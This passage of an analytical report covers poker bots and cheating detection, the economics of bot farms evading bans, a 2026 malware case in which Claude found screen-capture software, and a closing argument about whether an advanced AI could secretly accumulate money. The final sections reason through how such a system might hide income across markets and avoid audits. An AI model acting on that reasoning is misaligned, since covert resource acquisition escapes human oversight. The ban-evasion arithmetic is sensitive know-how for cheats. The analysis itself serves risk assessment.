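Regan explains how an accuser acting in good faith can get such a case wrong. An engine's top-ranked move changes as it calculates, so an accuser may count a match if the player's move ranked first at any point. People also notice a run of good moves after a game and then test only that run. Poker players who check selected hands against a solver can make the same mistake.

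An accused chess player can show their strength in person. Kramnik once resigned an online game against José Martínez after one move, apparently because he suspected cheating. Martínez later beat him by 14½ points to 11½ in a match in Madrid. Those 26 games are good evidence that Martínez could compete with Kramnik, though they don't prove that he never cheated online. An accused poker player would need to play tens of thousands of hands to offer similar evidence.

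### How far chess resembles poker

People have kept playing chess online even though superhuman engines are now available to ordinary players. Chess.com had 9.7 million daily users in early 2026, nearly 18% more than a year earlier. Most of the cheaters it caught gained little, and prize events continued because organisers added more checks. Online poker could plausibly survive widespread access to strong programs in the same way.

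But cheating is easier to detect in chess. Both players see every move, and many positions have one clearly best choice, so anyone with the record of a game can compare its moves with an engine's. In the bluffing game, Ann should bluff with half her worthless hands, so neither a bluff nor a check is suspicious by itself. Even an operator that could see her cards would need about 100 worthless hands to tell whether she was bluffing 50% or 60% of the time.

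A chess engine also wins nearly every game against people, so the cheat's rating rises quickly. The site then matches the account with stronger opponents, and the account's results attract attention. A poker bot that wins 5 bb/100 loses often enough to look human, and it can keep choosing tables with weak players.

The biggest difference is that every seat at a real-money poker table is a chance to make money. Most chess cheats in the published figures were not playing for money, so their small gains don't show what poker bots earn. A chess cheat caught after 52 games has won some rating points, while a bot's owner who withdraws winnings every week may already have thousands of dollars by the time the bot is caught.

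Chess.com also has less to lose from a ban than a poker site does, since it doesn't take a share of each game.

Cameras would especially hurt bot farms, because they would need a convincing person in front of each account instead of one employee looking after ten. But Chess.com monitors a few hundred people for a few hours at a time, whereas poker sites run all day. If monitoring cost $1 an hour for each player, a site could pay for it from the roughly $7 an hour that an average player pays in rake at one $0.50/$1 table. At $0.05/$0.10, a player paying the same number of big blinds in rake would bring in only about 70 cents an hour, which is less than the monitoring would cost. Recreational players, whom the site needs, might also refuse to let it film their homes.

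## Whether hidden profits from better play can grow without provoking a response

A poker site that can't watch every player on camera needs time to find a bot, and the bot can win money in the meantime. The argument against those winnings growing for years without a response is that growth itself provokes one. Every hand a bot plays adds to the evidence against it. As the number of bots rises, they play each other more often, and the people who lose to them run out of money or leave. Large losses also give operators and rival professionals a reason to investigate.

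### What an account takes before a ban

If the chance of a ban is the same on every hand, then on average

take per account = profit per hand ÷ chance of a ban per hand − costs

The account in the worked month makes $5,625 over 112,500 hands, or $0.05 a hand. If the operator bans such accounts after 50,000 hands on average, each makes an average of $2,500 before costs, in about 11 days of play. If an account again costs $400 to set up and the operator seizes a $200 balance, the average profit is $1,900.

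Half of the accounts would last fewer than about 35,000 hands, but one in 20 would, purely through luck, last more than 150,000 and make at least $7,500 before costs.

An owner with plenty of spare identities cares less about each account than about what the tables pay every month. The last column below assumes that the owner replaces each banned account at once and keeps playing 112,500 hands a month:

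| Bot | Profit per hand | Average hands before a ban | Take per account after costs | Profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $0.05 | 50,000 | $1,900 | $4,275 |
| Wins twice as much | $0.10 | 50,000 | $4,400 | $9,900 |
| Wins twice as much, with twice as many bans | $0.10 | 25,000 | $1,900 | $8,550 |
| Plays cautiously | $0.03 | 200,000 | $5,400 | about $3,040 |

Winning twice as much doubles the monthly profit even if it also doubles the number of bans. Cautious play almost triples the profit from each account but cuts the monthly profit by more than a quarter. It is the better choice only when each ban costs more than about $1,330. A ban could easily cost that much if it led the operator to the owner's other accounts, or if the owner was running out of people willing to lend their names. That may be why Bot Farm Corporation wanted its bots to win only just enough.

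Assuming a constant chance of a ban is a simplification, because an operator learns more about an account the longer it plays. But an owner can retire accounts early. Suppose the operator needs 50,000 hands to be sure about an account. An owner who stops at 40,000 hands has won $2,000, withdraws the whole balance, and pays only $400 for the next identity. That leaves 4 cents a hand, slightly more than the 3.8 cents left after bans in the worked example.

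At $0.05 a hand, each suspected bot at QQPK would have made about $75 over its three months, too little to pay for a $400 account.

### Many accounts, one program

A new identity gives the owner an account with no history, but the program still plays the same way. Each additional copy gives analysts more hands to compare, so it can put the others at risk.

Suppose every extra account raises the chance of a ban for all of them by a tenth of its original level. With 11 accounts, each is then twice as likely to get banned on any hand as a single account would be:

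| Accounts | Average hands before a ban | Monthly profit per account | Total monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | $4,275 | $4,275 |
| 10 | about 26,300 | $3,060 | $30,600 |
| 16 | 20,000 | $2,250 | $36,000 |
| 30 | about 12,800 | $360 | $10,800 |
| 33 | about 11,900 | −$45 | about −$1,500 |

The one-tenth figure is invented, and no operator has published anything that would allow an estimate. But with any such link between accounts, total profit eventually stops growing and then falls.

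The owner's bots also end up playing each other. Sixteen accounts at six tables each fill 96 seats. If the site has 100 six-seat tables at that stake and the bots sit at random, a bot will face an average of 0.8 of the owner's other bots at each table, and the owner will pay rake on money that only moves between their own accounts. The owner could keep the bots apart, but accounts that never meet also look suspicious, as the four at Full Tilt did in 2007. Rival players also have more reason to study a program they play against every day.

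An owner can avoid much of this by spreading accounts across sites. In this example, sixteen accounts on each of ten sites that don't share information would make $360,000 a month. The farm in the 2020 leak played on 50 sites. Writing several programs that play differently would also help, though each would need testing over millions of hands.

### When the losing players leave

Recreational players can respond to bots without knowing about them, by losing their money sooner and quitting. If 100 recreational players join a hypothetical site each month and a tenth of those present leave, their number settles at 1,000. If each loses $50 a month, the site and the winning players share $50,000 a month.

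Bots then arrive and raise the average loss to $80 a month, and the share of players leaving doubles to a fifth:

| Months after the bots arrive | Recreational players | Their total monthly losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $80,000 |
| 3 | 756 | about $60,500 |
| 6 | 631 | about $50,500 |
| 12 | 534 | about $42,700 |
| Eventually | 500 | $40,000 |

For about six months there is more money to win than before the bots came, and after that there is less. If the site's reputation also suffers and only 60 new players join each month, the amount to win eventually falls to $24,000.

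An owner who controlled every bot on the site might hold back to protect this income. When several groups compete, each has a reason to win as fast as it can, because any money it leaves would mostly go to the others. Anyone who plans to quit within six months has even less reason to hold back.

However, the evidence that bots drive players away is thin. No one appears to have publicly measured how many people quit because of bots rather than because they lost to good human players, and Doug Polk doubted that most players minded occasional losses to bots. Losing players probably limit bots' profits in the long run, but their reactions are a slow and unreliable sign of bots.

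### The operations that nobody counts

One reply is that the known cases are a poor sample. In a hypothetical group of 100 bot seats, each plays 1.35 million hands a year at a profit of $0.05 a hand. Ninety seats belong to careless owners and each lose an account every 50,000 hands, while the other ten belong to careful owners and each lose one every two million. In a year, operators would ban about 2,430 of the careless owners' accounts and about seven of the careful owners'.

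The careful owners therefore make a tenth of the money but account for only 0.3% of the bans. Their accounts take $100,000 each on average, forty times as much as the careless owners' accounts. Someone studying a list of bans would see very few of these accounts and might conclude that bots never earn much.

The response has also been slow in cases that became public. Matt Mazur ran bots on PokerStars for 23 months, and Bot Farm Corporation's founders were still in business more than a decade after their program entered international contests. Some private club owners, who should have removed the bots, had invited them in.

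But even a perfectly hidden group can win only what other players lose. By the earlier estimate, one bot at every table in the world would win between a tenth and a fifth of operators' revenue, or $300 million to $600 million a year if that revenue is about $3 billion. A secret group could be much richer than any known one and still be small compared with businesses in other industries. If it kept growing, its bots would eventually make up a noticeable share of all players.

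### The malware case of 2026

Someone who can see opponents' cards can profit without weak opponents or a better strategy. In the bluffing game, equilibrium play gives Ann $75 of the $100 pot on average and leaves Bob $25. If Bob can secretly see Ann's hand, he folds whenever she bets with a strong hand and calls whenever she bluffs. His average rises to $75, though Ann has made no mistake. If she stops bluffing, he still gets $50 on average.

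A superuser, who can see opponents' cards, can profit at high-stakes tables full of excellent players, where a bot would struggle to beat the rake. Richards recalls that a superuser at Absolute Poker and Ultimate Bet took millions from players in the late 2000s. WeLiveSecurity's *the trojan games odlanor malware cheats at poker* (2015) described malware that showed its operator the cards of infected opponents.

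In the 2026 case, an attacker tampered with copies of Jurojin and IntuitiveTables, two legitimate programs that help people play several tables at once. Through the altered copies, selected players also received a remote-access tool that let the attacker watch their screens during play. The poker sites' own systems were not involved. Conneller reports *WIRED*'s finding that the altered software may have reached more than 1,000 people, although the attacker activated it only against chosen high-stakes players. Jurojin knew of about 30 targets.

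The dates of the tampering are uncertain. Jurojin first said that it lasted from June 2025 to June 2026, according to Sofen, but later said that it ended in January 2026. Players had noticed suspicious results before June 2025, and Sofen's *Is a New Superuser Targeting High-Stakes Online Poker Players?* (2026) reported a timeline going back to 2024. The attacker also ran fake websites that imitated poker rooms and tools, which may have provided an earlier way in.

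A player discovered the tool partly by accident. On 25 September 2026, a professional whom *WIRED* calls Alex asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to look at his poker statistics after a database failure. Claude found the remote-access program and signs that someone had captured his screen during 11 sessions. The same opponent was at the table in ten of them. Alex estimated his losses at about $30,000, according to Antipov (2026), in *Покеристы проигрывали миллионы, не зная, что соперник видит их карты*, a Russian summary of the *WIRED* report. Four days later, an anonymous researcher warned other players on X.

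Players have publicly named a suspect. According to InternetUA's *Карти на стіл. Сотні гравців в онлайн-покер стали жертвами хакерської атаки* (2026), *WIRED* withheld the name because nobody had brought charges, and the accused did not answer its request for comment. Nobody had yet brought charges when Antipov's article appeared on 1 November.

*WIRED*'s sources estimated total losses at between $1.5 million and $4 million. The bot farm in the 2020 leak won a similar amount, $3 million, but needed 60,000 sessions and a staff.

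A high win rate also makes an early ban much less costly to the cheat. A superuser winning 50 bb/100 at $25/$50 would make $25 a hand. If they were banned after only 4,000 hands, they would keep $100,000, provided they had already withdrawn it. A bot's owner making $2,500 an account would need 40 accounts and two million hands to match that.

### How the sites reacted to the superuser

One site caught the suspicious account within a week of its first hands there. Patrick Leonard, who represents the site, said "it was obvious he had more information than other players", even though the security team didn't know how he got it. Richards doesn't name the site, but it may be CoinPoker. According to Antipov, CoinPoker banned a suspicious account and returned more than $100,000 to players. ClubWPT Gold also banned a linked account and reimbursed one player.

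Other sites took much longer. Leonard said that around 100 players had raised suspicions about the account years earlier, but it had kept winning and withdrawing money elsewhere. Patrick Howard, a poker coach, sent GGPoker a report in September asking for an investigation. GGPoker's software ban followed in October, after the scandal became public.

ACR Poker refused to refund players after reviewing two million hands and finding no evidence of cheating, a conclusion that some players question. How much the finding shows depends on which hands the site examined and how. Suppose a cheat wins 50 bb/100 over 2,000 hands while watching an opponent's screen and breaks even over another 98,000. Their overall win rate is an unremarkable 1 bb/100. To detect this, a review would have to isolate the hands against known targets or test whether the cheat's decisions fitted the hidden cards. ACR may have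 done this. It may also be that nobody used the tool to cheat on its tables, since an infected computer doesn't show where the attacker played.

If an account with results this suspicious could last for years on some sites, a program that wins 5 bb/100 and often loses could plausibly last longer. This supports the view that the best bots remain hidden. But the eventual response extended far beyond one account, as GGPoker changed the rules for all its customers and outside developers released a tool for finding other superusers. A bot owner who relied on third-party software at GGPoker could have lost their setup because of another player's cheating.

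### The argument from poker to advanced AI

Poker offers an argument against expecting an AI system that makes better decisions than humans to acquire money quickly, perhaps before anyone reacts. The argument is this report's own reconstruction from the evidence. By 2019, $144 of rented computing was enough to prepare a superhuman program for six-player poker. Many people had the skill to build something similar and an obvious financial reason to use it. Yet there is no good evidence that anyone has taken a large share of the world's poker money.

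On one view, poker bot operators were held back by their need for identities, ways to withdraw money and seats opposite weak opponents. Better play could not supply these, and they became harder to find as the operators expanded. Other people were also trying to stop the operators. A more capable AI system might meet similar obstacles elsewhere, so its income could grow more slowly than its abilities, which would give people time to notice and respond.

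The opposing argument, also a reconstruction, is that poker has limits that most valuable work does not. Even a perfect poker program can't win more than its opponents lose. Once a program plays well, further improvement earns little, whereas a better researcher or engineer may produce something that nobody could make before. A poker bot also becomes useless when the weak players leave, while a general system could switch to other work.

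Small limits in each market might then matter less. A system that could earn as much in each of 100 unrelated markets as a bot playing at one in every hundred poker tables would make $300 million to $600 million a year while taking only a small share of each market. Poker provides little evidence about whether it could remain hidden in all 100.

The people running bots were also mostly small groups. Facebook, with far greater resources, chose not to use Pluribus for money. A poor result for a few programmers renting identities would not show what a large, determined organisation could earn. More money might have made accounts easier to run, but it would not have enlarged the market by creating more weak players.

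AI companies have already brought in far more money by selling access to capable systems than there is in poker. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026. That is roughly 170 to 330 times what one bot at every online poker table might win in a year. The comparison favours the companies because it counts their revenue before costs but the bots' winnings after rake.

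This revenue is strong evidence that AI capability can turn into resources, but much weaker evidence that hidden profits can grow. Customers know they are paying the companies and usually expect to benefit, so they come back, whereas a poker bot's opponents tend to have less to lose the longer they play. The revenue also belongs to companies run by people, not to the AI systems. A system trying to build up money secretly would have to avoid the customer contracts, tax records and audits of an ordinary business.

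Cheating is another way to profit that a match against professionals doesn't measure. A system that could both play poker and break into computers would not need to rely on better play. The malware case suggests that stealing information can earn much more per hand than playing well with legitimate information. In that case, a general AI system also helped the victim: Claude found in one investigation what several poker sites had missed. If attackers and defenders both have such systems, the advantage may depend on who looks first and whether anyone acts on what they find.

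Moving between markets would not remove every obstacle, because many markets use the same banks and exchanges. GGPoker's search for the alleged superuser's money, for example, led it to Coinbase. A system with a hundred small sources of income might look harmless to each market's operator but still attract attention at the bank or exchange where it pooled the money. It could pay people to hold the money separately, as bot farms pay people to lend their names, but it would have to trust them to hand the money over.
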